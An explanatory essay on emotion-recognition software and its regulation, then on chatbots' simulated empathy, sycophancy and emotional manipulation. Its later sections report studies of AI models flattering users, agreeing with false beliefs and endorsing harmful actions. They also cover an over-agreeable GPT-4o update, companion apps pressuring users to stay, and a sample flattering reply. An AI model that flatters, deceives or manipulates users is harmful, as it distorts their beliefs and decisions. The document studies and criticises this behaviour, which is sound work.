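Some disagreement remains. According to *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception* (2025), newer versions of basic-emotion theory allow for context but still treat typical expressions as signals of specific emotions. However, neither camp's current view supports a product that infers feelings from the face alone. The simplest classifiers rely on a strict version of the theory that its defenders have largely given up.

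Better software could also use the voice, the words, the situation and a record of how each person usually behaves. This is close to how people judge emotions, and it should improve accuracy. But it requires collecting much more data about each person, which would make the monitoring more intrusive.

### Whose feelings the software gets wrong

Expressions and their interpretation vary between groups, so errors do not fall on everyone equally, which makes them more troubling. *The relational ground of emotion* (2026) cites one study in which Trobriand Islanders read a standard "fear" face as threatening or aggressive, and another in which East Asian participants sorted the six supposedly basic emotions into four categories.

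There is also evidence that people in different cultures use facial expressions in similar ways. According to an abstract reprinted by Bownds (2020), Cowen and colleagues used machine learning to study 16 types of expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. The links between expressions and social contexts, such as weddings and sporting contests, were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world. This is strong support for shared patterns, although the study measured which expressions appear in which contexts, not what people felt. A product built in one region would probably work partly in another, which may be riskier than failing outright because its errors could go unnoticed.

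Software can also treat racial groups differently when their expressions are alike. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Lauren Rhue (2018) ran official photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial systems. One, Face++, rated Black players as angrier than white players even after she accounted for how much they smiled. Both systems may have changed since then, so the result is weak evidence about current products, but it shows why an employer should ask for error rates by group. Dawel and colleagues note that the standard photographs were developed mainly in Western settings and lack demographic diversity.

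Disability can disconnect people's facial expressions from their feelings. People with emotional facial paresis, a result of neurological damage, can smile on purpose but do not smile spontaneously when pleased. People with volitional paresis smile at a joke but cannot smile on request. Software that scores shop workers on friendliness would penalise someone with volitional paresis for failing to smile at each customer. Autism and blindness can also affect people's facial expressions.

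### What 80% accuracy means for 1,000 workers

Suppose a company installs a distress detector for its 1,000 employees, 50 of whom (5%) are distressed. Suppose also that the detector flags 80% of the employees who are distressed (its *sensitivity*) and does not flag 80% of those who aren't (its *specificity*).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distressed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
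| Not distressed | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 230 people, of whom 40 are distressed. In general,

share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)),

where the base rate is the share of people who are distressed. Here that gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%. A manager who learns that the detector is "80% accurate" will probably assume that a flagged worker has an 80% chance of being distressed.

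The figure is low mostly because the base rate of distress is low. Workers who are not distressed outnumber those who are by 19 to 1, so even a modest error rate among the non-distressed produces more false flags than correct ones. Raising both sensitivity and specificity to 95% would still leave half the flags wrong.

Running the detector repeatedly can make this worse. If its errors were independent from week to week, five weekly checks would wrongly flag about 639 of the 950 workers at least once. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since someone whose resting face looks unhappy will have the same face next week. Fewer people would then get a false flag, but the same people would keep getting them. If specificity fell to 60% for some group, its members would get twice as many false flags as their colleagues.

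### The objection from unreliability

One objection to emotion recognition depends on these errors:

1. The software is often wrong about individuals.
2. Employers and schools will use its output in decisions that matter to them.
3. It is wrong to disadvantage someone on such weak evidence.

The first premise is well supported for software that relies mainly on faces. Whether the second holds depends on how the flag is used. If a flag leads only to a private offer of counselling, the 190 mistaken offers do little harm, and 40 distressed people may get help. Doctors accept similar numbers in screening tests because they follow up with a better test. If a flag goes into a performance review, most of the people it affects will have been flagged by mistake.

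Managers misread faces too, and people's confidence in their readings can be misplaced. Dawel and colleagues describe research in which people judged trustworthiness poorly from faces, yet these judgements still influenced votes and criminal sentences. But a worker can tell a manager that she was only tired. A score whose basis neither of them can see is much harder to dispute, and one system can repeat the same mistake across thousands of workplaces.

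This objection supports independent testing, reporting error rates by group and limits on use, but not a permanent ban, because the objection weakens as the software improves.

### Emotional privacy

The other objection would apply even to a perfect detector. *Emotional privacy* is a person's control over who learns what they feel and over what others do with that knowledge. The argument runs as follows:

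1. People have a strong interest in controlling who knows their feelings.
2. They exercise much of this control by managing their faces and voices.
3. Software that infers the feeling behind a managed face takes that control away.
4. At work and in school, it gives the knowledge to someone with power over them.
5. Using it there therefore wrongs them, unless they have freely agreed or there is a strong enough reason.

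Psychological research supports the second premise. Expressions are under both voluntary and involuntary control, and Dawel and colleagues give the example of smiling to hide anger at one's boss. If Maya could fool a detector with such a smile, she could keep her feelings private, so the more accurate the detector is, the more privacy she loses.

Emotion-recognition software can watch every meeting, keep the results for years and compare Maya with everyone else. Her colleagues read one another's faces all day too, and nobody calls it a violation, but a colleague sees a moment, interprets it with some knowledge of Maya, and usually forgets it. Maya also knows when a colleague is in the room and can adjust to that person.

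The case is harder when the inference helps. Suppose the manager correctly learns from the software that Maya was disappointed, so he apologises and praises her work. She is better off, and may be glad of the apology. She might still object that she never chose to tell him, and that he can now learn her feelings the same way in every later meeting, including those about her pay. The benefit counts in favour of the software, but Maya has still lost control over whether he knows how she feels.

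The objection is weaker when nobody with power over the person receives the result. A tutoring program that gives a frustrated pupil an easier problem and then discards the inference intrudes little on the pupil. It intrudes considerably more if it sends the teacher a weekly report on the pupil's frustration.

Wrong inferences can be a burden too. A worker who knows that a camera rates her mood has to look cheerful for it, even if the ratings are inaccurate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* warn that continuous monitoring through wearable devices may increase stress at work.

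### Consent when refusing is costly

Consent normally allows people to give up some privacy, as they do when they talk to a therapist. For that to work, they need to understand what they are agreeing to, and they must be able to refuse or withdraw without serious loss. (Researchers face a similar question with their participants.)

Employees are often not free to refuse consent. Someone who depends on a salary may sign any form they are given on their first day. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis of the state's bill, suggests that workers should not have to give up privacy for a job. Even if an employer promises not to punish refusal, once most staff agree, the few who refuse may look as if they have something to hide.

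Pupils have even less choice. The law usually requires them to attend school, they may be too young to understand the monitoring, and a parent who refuses it may worry about how the school will treat their child.

Consent is more plausible when the worker controls the results. A call-centre employee might choose to use voice analysis to practise staying calm, with nobody else seeing the scores. Her consent depends on being able to stop at any time without her manager knowing or caring.

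### The defenders' case

Much of the case for emotion recognition comes from settings where missing a real problem is worse than raising a false alarm. A camera that detects a lorry driver's drooping eyelids can sound an alarm before a crash. The system needs to infer only fatigue, which is a physical state, and it can warn the driver without telling the employer. It is reasonable to accept many false alarms because each one only briefly irritates the driver, whereas failing to detect fatigue may lead to deaths.

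The European Commission lists detecting depression, preventing suicide and detecting autism among the possible medical uses of emotion recognition. Patients usually want their clinician to know how they feel, and the clinician has a duty to use that knowledge for their benefit, which answers most of the privacy objection. Unreliability is still a problem, since a detector that is inaccurate in an office will not be more accurate in a clinic. Medical uses therefore need their own evidence of accuracy.

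Accessibility tools can help autistic people interpret colleagues' emotions, or give blind people information that others get by looking. Users choose these tools for their own benefit, but the people being observed may not have agreed to it. A tool can intrude less on those people, and make fewer mistakes, if it reports expressions and leaves the user to infer feelings. For example, it could tell a blind employee that a colleague is frowning and has looked away, which a sighted employee would see, rather than that he is angry, which may be false and is hard for the employee to check.

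Some employers also say they use emotion detection to look after their staff. In the example of 1,000 workers, the detector found 40 distressed people and missed 10. Employers could instead offer confidential counselling to all 1,000, including those 10, without inferring anyone's feelings. The case for emotion detection is stronger when no such alternative exists.

### The EU's ban at work and in education

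Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act prohibits selling, putting into service or using AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. It allows exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, not for consent. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

Recital 44 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's official explanation, draws on both objections. It lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the three problems Barrett and colleagues identified. It also calls these systems intrusive and points to the imbalance of power at work and in education, concerns that would remain however much the technology improved.

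Regulators had already reached a similar view under data protection law. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the 2022 Budapest Bank case, in which Hungary's data protection authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices. The authority stressed that employees are vulnerable because of their subordinate position.

The Commission's Guidelines, which are not binding, explain how it interprets the ban. Counting a newsreader's smiles falls outside it, but concluding that the newsreader is happy would be inferring an emotion. "Workplace" includes home offices, vehicles and job interviews, and "education" includes online courses and admissions tests. A call centre may not track its employees' anger, though it may track its customers'. The Guidelines make an exception for employees who use such a system to practise during training,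 but only if the results do not reach human resources or affect their jobs.

The Commission also reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses require an approved medical device. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not qualify. An employer may not monitor staff for burnout or depression, even with good intentions. It may monitor stress in someone operating dangerous machinery if the stress creates a specific danger, but it may not reuse the data to assess performance. Fatigue detection for drivers needs no exception because the Act does not treat fatigue as an emotion.

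The biggest gap in the ban is text. The Commission reads Article 5(1)(f) as covering only inferences from biometric data, meaning data from the body or its movements, such as a face, voice or gait. The article itself does not mention biometric data, but the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system does. On this reading, the ban covers inferring emotion from how someone types but not from what they write. If Maya tells a colleague in a company chat that she is fine, "whatever", her employer could use a language model to estimate her mood from the message without breaching the article, though data protection law would still apply. The limit made more sense when automated inferences came mainly from faces and voices, but language models now make many of them from words alone.

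It is also unclear whether the ban covers predictions about conduct. The Act's definition covers "emotions or intentions", while the ban names only emotions. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority read the ban as covering both, but FPF considers this unsettled, citing the example of software that uses faces in meetings to predict resignations. FPF also asks whether the ban covers a meeting transcription tool that infers emotions as a secondary feature.

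Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk. Organisations have had to notify people about it since 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. A later amendment postponed the main high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows. (The Act's separate bans on harmful manipulation can also apply.)

### California's AB 1883

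California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect *neural data*, meaning measurements of nervous system activity. The text gives no starting date, but the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026) gives 1 January 2027, when most new California laws take effect.

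The law covers more kinds of data than the EU's. Its definition of a surveillance tool takes in technology that gathers information about employees' conduct, bodies or communications, but not a supervisor who simply watches them. Because this includes communications, the ban appears to cover software that infers moods from emails or chat messages. But the law protects fewer people than the EU's, since it applies only to employees. It leaves out pupils and does not clearly cover job applicants.

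| Use | EU ban | California ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking call-centre workers' anger from their voices | Applies | Applies |
| Inferring employees' moods from their emails | Does not apply | Appears to apply |
| Rating job applicants' enthusiasm from video | Applies | Unclear |
| Inferring pupils' boredom from a classroom camera | Applies | Does not apply |
| Tracking customers' anger from their voices | Does not apply | Does not apply |

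California's law is ambiguous about safety. It does not prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An employer could read this as permission to infer emotions for safety reasons. Barnes & Thornburg read it as allowing safety tools only if they do not infer emotions or collect neural data. Under that stricter reading, an employer could not use AI to monitor a crane operator's stress, which the EU would sometimes allow. The law has no general medical exception, but it exempts some aviation, defence and space work where federal rules or contracts make the surveillance reasonably necessary.

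Enforcement may be the weak point. The maximum civil penalty is $500 per violation, and the legislature dropped an earlier provision that would have let employees sue. Barnes & Thornburg note that the total could grow quickly if each employee or each use counts as a separate violation. For the company with 1,000 workers, the maximum would be $500,000 if each employee counted as a violation, compared with $500 if the whole system counted as one.

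## Simulated empathy, deception and flattery

The European and Californian bans restrict what software may infer about people, but not what a chatbot may claim about itself, such as "My heart sank a little when I read that." Whether that sentence deceives Maya depends on how she takes it, and how much the deception matters depends partly on who benefits. Warmth also carries the risk that a system trained to please people may agree with them when they are wrong, which researchers have measured more thoroughly.

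### Does a display of care deceive?

The case against emulated empathy runs as follows:

1. A display of care implies a feeling.
2. The chatbot has no such feeling, or none that anyone can show.
3. The display leads the user to believe that it does.
4. Misleading people in this way is wrong.

A polite phrase can display care without implying a feeling. Bakir and McStay discuss the "uh-huh" of Apple's voice assistant Siri, which may prompt people to treat it as a social partner. Many users thank Siri although they know it has no feelings. "Uh-huh" only signals that Siri received the words, much as a recorded "sorry to keep you waiting" acknowledges a delay. Most of the reply to Maya also implies no feeling. "That sounds like a letdown" describes her situation and could be true whoever or whatever wrote it. "My heart sank" is different because it reports a feeling.

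Whether that report is false is harder to settle. The philosopher Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, defines robotic deception as a signal that violates the expectations people normally attach to it, usually by being false or misleading, and that serves some further end of the robot or a third party. He distinguishes three kinds:

- External state deception is about the world. The chatbot might assure Maya, without any grounds, that her manager always says "interesting" when he is impressed.
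- Superficial state deception suggests a capacity or inner state that the machine lacks, such as a sinking heart.
- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or state that the machine does have. The chatbot might tell Maya that it is only here to listen while it logs her mood for an advertiser.

Danaher argues that most of what people call superficial state deception is not deception. Nobody can observe another person's affection directly, so people judge it by behaviour. He would apply the same standard to machines, a view he calls *ethical behaviourism*. If a robot consistently behaves as if it cares, and does the full range of things that caring involves, people may treat its care as genuine. He doesn't think biology overrides this, because some people lack much of the usual brain tissue yet behave much like everyone else, and nobody dismisses their feelings as fake. He is making a claim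 about what counts as evidence and leaves open what feelings ultimately are.

This argument is weaker for language models. A person's tears are evidence of sadness because sadness usually causes them. A language model produces sad words because such words tend to follow bad news in its training text, and it would have learned to do so whether or not it could feel anything. Its behaviour also tends to fail Danaher's test of consistency, since different instructions could make the model that consoled Maya curt or indifferent. So there is little reason to believe that its heart sank. An unsupported claim can mislead even if it is true. A doctor who tells a patient that a lump is harmless without examining it has misled the patient, even if the doctor turns out to be right.

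### The user who knows it is a machine

Maya knows that she is talking to software, so it may seem that she can't be deceived. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares the illusions that technology creates to stage magic. As Bakir and McStay describe his view, designers and users create the illusion together, so he finds "deception" an unhelpful word and would judge the performance by its quality and consequences. Shevlin similarly distinguishes between ironic and sincere attributions of feelings to machines. People attribute motives to characters in novels ironically, knowing that the characters don't exist. If Maya reads "my heart sank" the same way, the sentence hasn't misled her.

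However, people can know they are talking to a machine and still believe it has feelings. Shevlin describes a study by Colombatto and Fleming in which two-thirds of respondents agreed at least partly that ChatGPT was conscious. He also thinks many Replika users mean what they say about their companions' feelings. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, adds that these systems invite people to experience their output as if it came from someone, even when they don't believe it did. A notice that reads "You are talking to an AI" corrects the belief that a person is typing but leaves open whether the AI has feelings.

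Philosophers also disagree about whether deception requires intent. Bakir and McStay contrast Sorell and Draper, who think it does, with Sharkey and Sharkey, who hold that a robot deceives people if its behaviour leads them to think it loves them, whatever anyone intended. The disagreement matters for language models because their developers may never have planned a sentence like "My heart sank." Preference training could have produced it because raters liked such sentences. But once a company knows that users take the sentence literally, it can no longer call the effect an accident.

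### When is the illusion wrong?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that people who imagine a relationship with a robot deceive themselves, and that this is wrong in itself because people have a duty to see the world as it is. Robert and Linda Sparrow applied a similar argument to care homes in *In the hands of machines?* (2006). They argued that people want to be loved and cared for, and that merely believing they are loved is a poor substitute.

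A strict duty to see the world as it is would rule out much harmless comfort. Most people accept white lies, and Bakir and McStay list placebos among the deceptions that people defend as well-intentioned. The Sparrows' argument is stronger when the illusion replaces something real, as it might for a person with dementia.

A woman with dementia might stroke the robot seal Paro every afternoon and believe it is alive. She may be unable to treat it as make-believe. Correcting her each day could upset her, and she would soon forget the explanation. Bakir and McStay report the view that any deception by a social robot must be proportionate to its benefit for the person it deceives. By that standard, Paro seems acceptable as long as her family still visits and staff still spend time with her, since she gains comfort and loses little by her mistake. If the home cut its staff because residents seemed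 content with their seals, the illusion would hide neglect.

A robot that deceives a patient with Alzheimer's disease into cooperating with treatment needs a stronger justification, because the deception affects what happens to her body. Children also need more protection than Maya does. Bakir and McStay note that young children may confuse appearance with reality, and that a child can come to care for a system that only imitates care. They favour prohibiting such systems for children in some circumstances, but not in all, since animated toys have always been part of play.

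For every kind of deception, Danaher recommends asking whose motives the robot's signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Roxane falls in love with a handsome young man whose letters another man writes. If a chatbot expresses sadness mainly so that Maya keeps paying for it, the display hides the company's interest from her. Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind and describes it as betrayal.

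The chatbot could have comforted Maya just as well without mentioning its heart, so the usual defence of a white lie, that the truth would have hurt more, doesn't apply. Bakir and McStay recommend that systems not feign mental states or report subjective experiences. They would allow some flexibility where pretence improves the experience, provided it has no real-world consequences and doesn't risk confusing anyone. General assistants should probably follow the strict version, because their makers can't tell whether the next user is Maya or a lonely twelve-year-old. The flexible version is easier to defend when an adult sets up a fictional character in a companion app, because that user has asked for pretence.

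### What machine empathy is worth

People disagree about the value of a chatbot's comfort even when it makes no false claims. The psychologist Anat Perry argued in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) that empathy matters partly because it takes effort. People can't attend closely to everyone's distress, so a friend who attends to someone's distress shows that the person matters to them. A chatbot would respond the same way to anyone who typed the same words.

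Writing about health care in 2021, Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather object more strongly. According to Bakir and McStay, they consider simulated empathy the opposite of empathy, because it triggers social responses in the recipient's brain when no living being is attuned to the recipient's emotions. But films and novels also trigger such responses, and few people think this wrongs the audience. The objection therefore seems to depend on the recipient being misled about whether a living being is responding, which honest design could partly prevent.

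Michael Inzlicht and colleagues defend machine empathy in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024). Empathising tires people, so they often avoid it, and they find it easier to empathise with people like themselves. A chatbot doesn't tire and is available at any hour. Their argument is about how expressions of empathy affect the recipient, so it doesn't require the machine to feel anything.

The two sides are partly talking about different goods: Inzlicht and colleagues focus on comfort, which a chatbot may well provide, while Perry focuses on the knowledge that somebody cares, which a chatbot can't honestly provide. The value of the comfort therefore depends on what it replaces. Maya gains something and gives up little if she would otherwise lie awake alone. If she would otherwise have called her sister, she may feel just as soothed but miss the evidence that her sister cares.

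Comfort can also do harm that the recipient doesn't notice. Bakir and McStay describe the philosopher Mlonyeni's worry about "emotional bubbles", which arise when an AI learns to mirror a user's attitudes. The user feels that someone else has confirmed those attitudes, although the system has only reflected them. People who get used to this may be less prepared for friends who see things differently.

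### What changes when people learn the source

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin, Perry and colleagues tested how much the value of an empathic reply depends on believing that a person cares. In experiments with more than 6,000 participants, they gave people the same AI-written replies and changed only whether the label named a human or an AI as the author. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care, such as "My heart sank".

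Yidan Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024). AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones did, but people felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from AI. Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. The words help on their own, as Inzlicht and colleagues would expect, and they help more when people believe that someone who cares wrote them, as Perry would expect. A company that hides the source gets this added benefit by deceiving its users.

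Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether labelling a reply as AI-written also protects people from bad advice. In one experiment, 801 Americans imagined themselves in a conflict where most people would say they were in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. An AI had written every reply, but the researchers told half of the participants that a person had.

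Participants who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less, rating its integrity about 1.1 points lower and its quality about 0.6 points lower on a seven-point scale. But approving replies shifted their judgement of their own behaviour about as much as they did for participants who thought the advice came from a person. This gives little reason to expect an "AI" label to protect people from flattery, although the experiment might have missed a small effect, and reading about an imagined conflict is different from confiding in a chatbot for months. Labels are still worthwhile because people care who is comforting them and have a right to know.

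### How training can reward agreement

Preference training rewards replies that raters like. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of the research, reports that replies matching a user's stated view often get higher ratings, so training on those ratings can make a model less truthful.

Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose an agreeable but wrong reply over a correct one 55% of the time. Under the scoring formula for preference training, the agreeable reply then leads by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points. Developers usually penalise the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard mathematical version of this training, the ideal result is

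new odds of the agreeable reply = old odds × e^(score lead / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model used to give the two replies equally often and β is 0.1, it ends up giving the agreeable reply about 88% of the time. Real training only approximates this, but the example shows how a model can become much more sycophantic than its raters ever wanted.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim,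 Hafner and Rocher (2026) see the withdrawal as part of a wider problem with training models to have appealing personalities.

### Does warmth make models less accurate?

To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, including GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama. They then asked the original and the warm models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

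The warm models made more mistakes on all four kinds of question. The gap grew when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief, as the figures from Ibrahim and colleagues show:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
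| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |

In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so lost knowledge doesn't explain the gap. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only to 7.0 points. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better, which suggests that warmth caused the gap. Instructing models to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

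Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this explanation. They rebuilt the training set with 15,870 conversations and added a version that kept the original replies, without changing their tone. Training on the original replies often did as much damage as training on the warm ones. One small Llama model's score on common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either version. A DeepSeek model's mathematics score fell from 82% to 55% with the original replies and to 59% with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem was a mismatch between long, casual conversations and short test questions.

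The two studies conflict less than they appear. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, which may have weakened the models' abilities regardless of tone. They also used mostly different models. Their results show that researchers can't attribute every lost point to warmth, but they don't explain why the cold models in the earlier study did so well.

Shi and colleagues also found a cost of warmth themselves. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. In one version every reply was warm. In the other the tone suited the task, for example direct for mathematics, firm with users seeking agreement, and warm for emotional support. Training on the all-warm version did much less damage to general abilities than the casual conversations had. But all three models scored lower on a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure:

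| Model | Before training | All replies warm | Tone suited to the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Matching the tone to the task avoided much of this loss, although the firm replies may also have taught the models to disagree, so tone may not be the only reason. Shi and colleagues directly rewarded models for empathy and still found some trade-off with other abilities.

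The effect also varies between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports tests of 13 small open models with more and less agreeable personalities. Agreeable personalities made some models, such as Qwen 2.5 7B, considerably more sycophantic, but had little effect on others and made some less sycophantic. Warmth can reduce accuracy, particularly when developers apply it to everything, but how much depends heavily on the model and its training. Most of this evidence comes from small or older models, so companies need to measure the effect in their current ones.

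### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

A model can also flatter people without getting any facts wrong. Cheng and colleagues call this *social sycophancy*, meaning excessive approval of users themselves, including their actions and self-image. They found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also endorsed 47% of potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

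Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The news site The Decoder describes a post by someone who hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

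Three experiments then tested how approval affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The changes in the table compare participants who received approval with those who received disapproval:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
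| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, AI or human label | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. This may be partly because approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Participants still rated the approving replies as better, and were 13% more likely to say they would return for advice after receiving one. A company that judges its chatbot by ratings and return visits would therefore tend to choose the flattering version.

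These experiments compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to stand firm. The experiments also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, and intentions often fade. But even a small effect could matter, because many people ask chatbots for relationship advice.

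Participants' judgements of themselves depended on whether a reply approved of what they had done. Whether the reply was warm or neutral made no significant difference, so making chatbots sound colder would probably not prevent this harm.

### Telling kindness from flattery

Suppose Maya returns the next morning with an email to her manager's boss. It accuses the manager of humiliating her on purpose, and she asks the chatbot what it thinks.

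A flattering reply might be: "You have every right to be furious. He obviously felt threatened by your work and wanted to humiliate you. This email is brave and brilliantly written. Send it."

A kind reply might be: "Getting one word back after two weeks of work would sting. But 'interesting' doesn't show that he meant to humiliate you, and you state that as a fact in the email. You could first ask him what he thought of the presentation. I can help you word that or revise this email. It's your decision whether to send either."

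Both replies acknowledge Maya's feelings. The flattering one also invents a motive for the manager, praises Maya more than the facts support and urges her to do something she can't easily undo. The kind reply says plainly where it disagrees and leaves the decision to her. A reply that read only "There is no evidence of intent" would be accurate but would ignore how she feels. A reply can also flatter without sounding warm. "Your assessment is correct. Send the email" is as sycophantic as the effusive version.

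Another way to tell them apart is to check what changes the chatbot's assessment. Its view of the manager should stay the same if Maya simply insists that she is right, but should change if she produces a message in which he admits that he set out to embarrass her. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) builds both requirements into a test with 500 scenarios. A simulated user exchanges five messages with the model, pressing it to agree. An automated judge then scores sycophancy separately from whether the model acknowledges the user's feelings accurately and respects their choices.

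Scoring empathy and sycophancy separately matters because people easily confuse them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people who perceive a chatbot as sycophantic also tend to perceive it as empathic. High empathy ratings may therefore partly reflect flattery. But a test that treats every sympathetic phrase as sycophancy would push developers towards cold replies.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models and found that they tended either to give in to the user or, when told to put accuracy first, to become cold and dismissive. The failure rates probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary conversation, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and favoured those on which another model had failed. But the test shows that simply telling a model to be accurate can stop it from giving in while making it cold.

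More specific instructions help with some problems. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts, it avoided most of the accuracy loss that general warmth had caused. Sycophancy was harder to remove. When it had to choose between a sycophantic answer and an independent one, GPT-4o-mini chose the sycophantic one 89% of the time, even with the best of their instructions. Training a small Llama model with a suitable tone for each task raised its share of independent answers from 3.7% to only 9.6%.

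Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. This would address the cause more directly, since a model that has mostly seen warmth paired with agreement has had little chance to learn to disagree warmly. They consider it an open question whether such training can fully preserve both warmth and accuracy.

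## Manipulation through emotion

While a flattering chatbot goes along with what a user already thinks, a manipulative one tries to change what they think or do, perhaps to get them to renew a subscription, back a policy or stay in a conversation they want to leave. Several companion apps use emotional manipulation when users say goodbye, and it keeps people talking for longer. Emotion seems to matter less in political persuasion. In the largest experiments, chatbots changed people's views more by making many factual claims than by using emotional techniques or personal data, and a good share of those claims were inaccurate.

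### What counts as manipulation

*Persuasion*, in the broad sense, is any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does, by fair or unfair means. Suppose a company wants Maya to keep paying for its chatbot. It has several options:

- Rational persuasion: the chatbot tells her accurately what she would lose and what renewal costs, and she weighs it up.
- Nudging: the renewal page selects the annual plan in advance, but she can change it with one click.
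- Coercion: the company threatens to delete two years of conversations unless she renews.
- Deception: the chatbot says that the price will double tomorrow, which is false.
- Emotional pressure: the chatbot raises the subscription on evenings when she sounds lowest, or hints that it will suffer without her.

*Manipulation* is influence that works by bypassing or undermining a person's capacity to reason. It includes emotional pressure. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also includes deception, since a false belief spoils the reasoning that follows from it. Coercion is different because it takes away a person's options but leaves intact their ability to reason about the threat. A nudge rearranges a person's options, and it becomes manipulative if it works only because they don't notice it.

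Appeals to emotion are not always manipulative. A doctor who says a lump needs testing this week frightens the patient, and the fear helps the patient see how urgent the test is. Causing the same fear would be manipulative if the doctor knew the lump was harmless and wanted the fee.

Akbulut and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is the wrong done by the way someone is influenced, and it occurs even if the attempt fails. *Outcome harm* is the damage that follows, so it requires that the influence work and that the change be bad for the person. If Maya ignores the hint that her chatbot will suffer, she experiences only process harm. A man whose family tricks him into seeing a doctor may experience process harm and end up healthier. (The EU's ban on manipulative AI depends mainly on outcomes.)

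### Hidden influence or faulty states of mind

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Robert Noggle holds that manipulation puts someone in a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the facts, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. The two accounts classify most lies the same way, so telling them apart requires harder cases.

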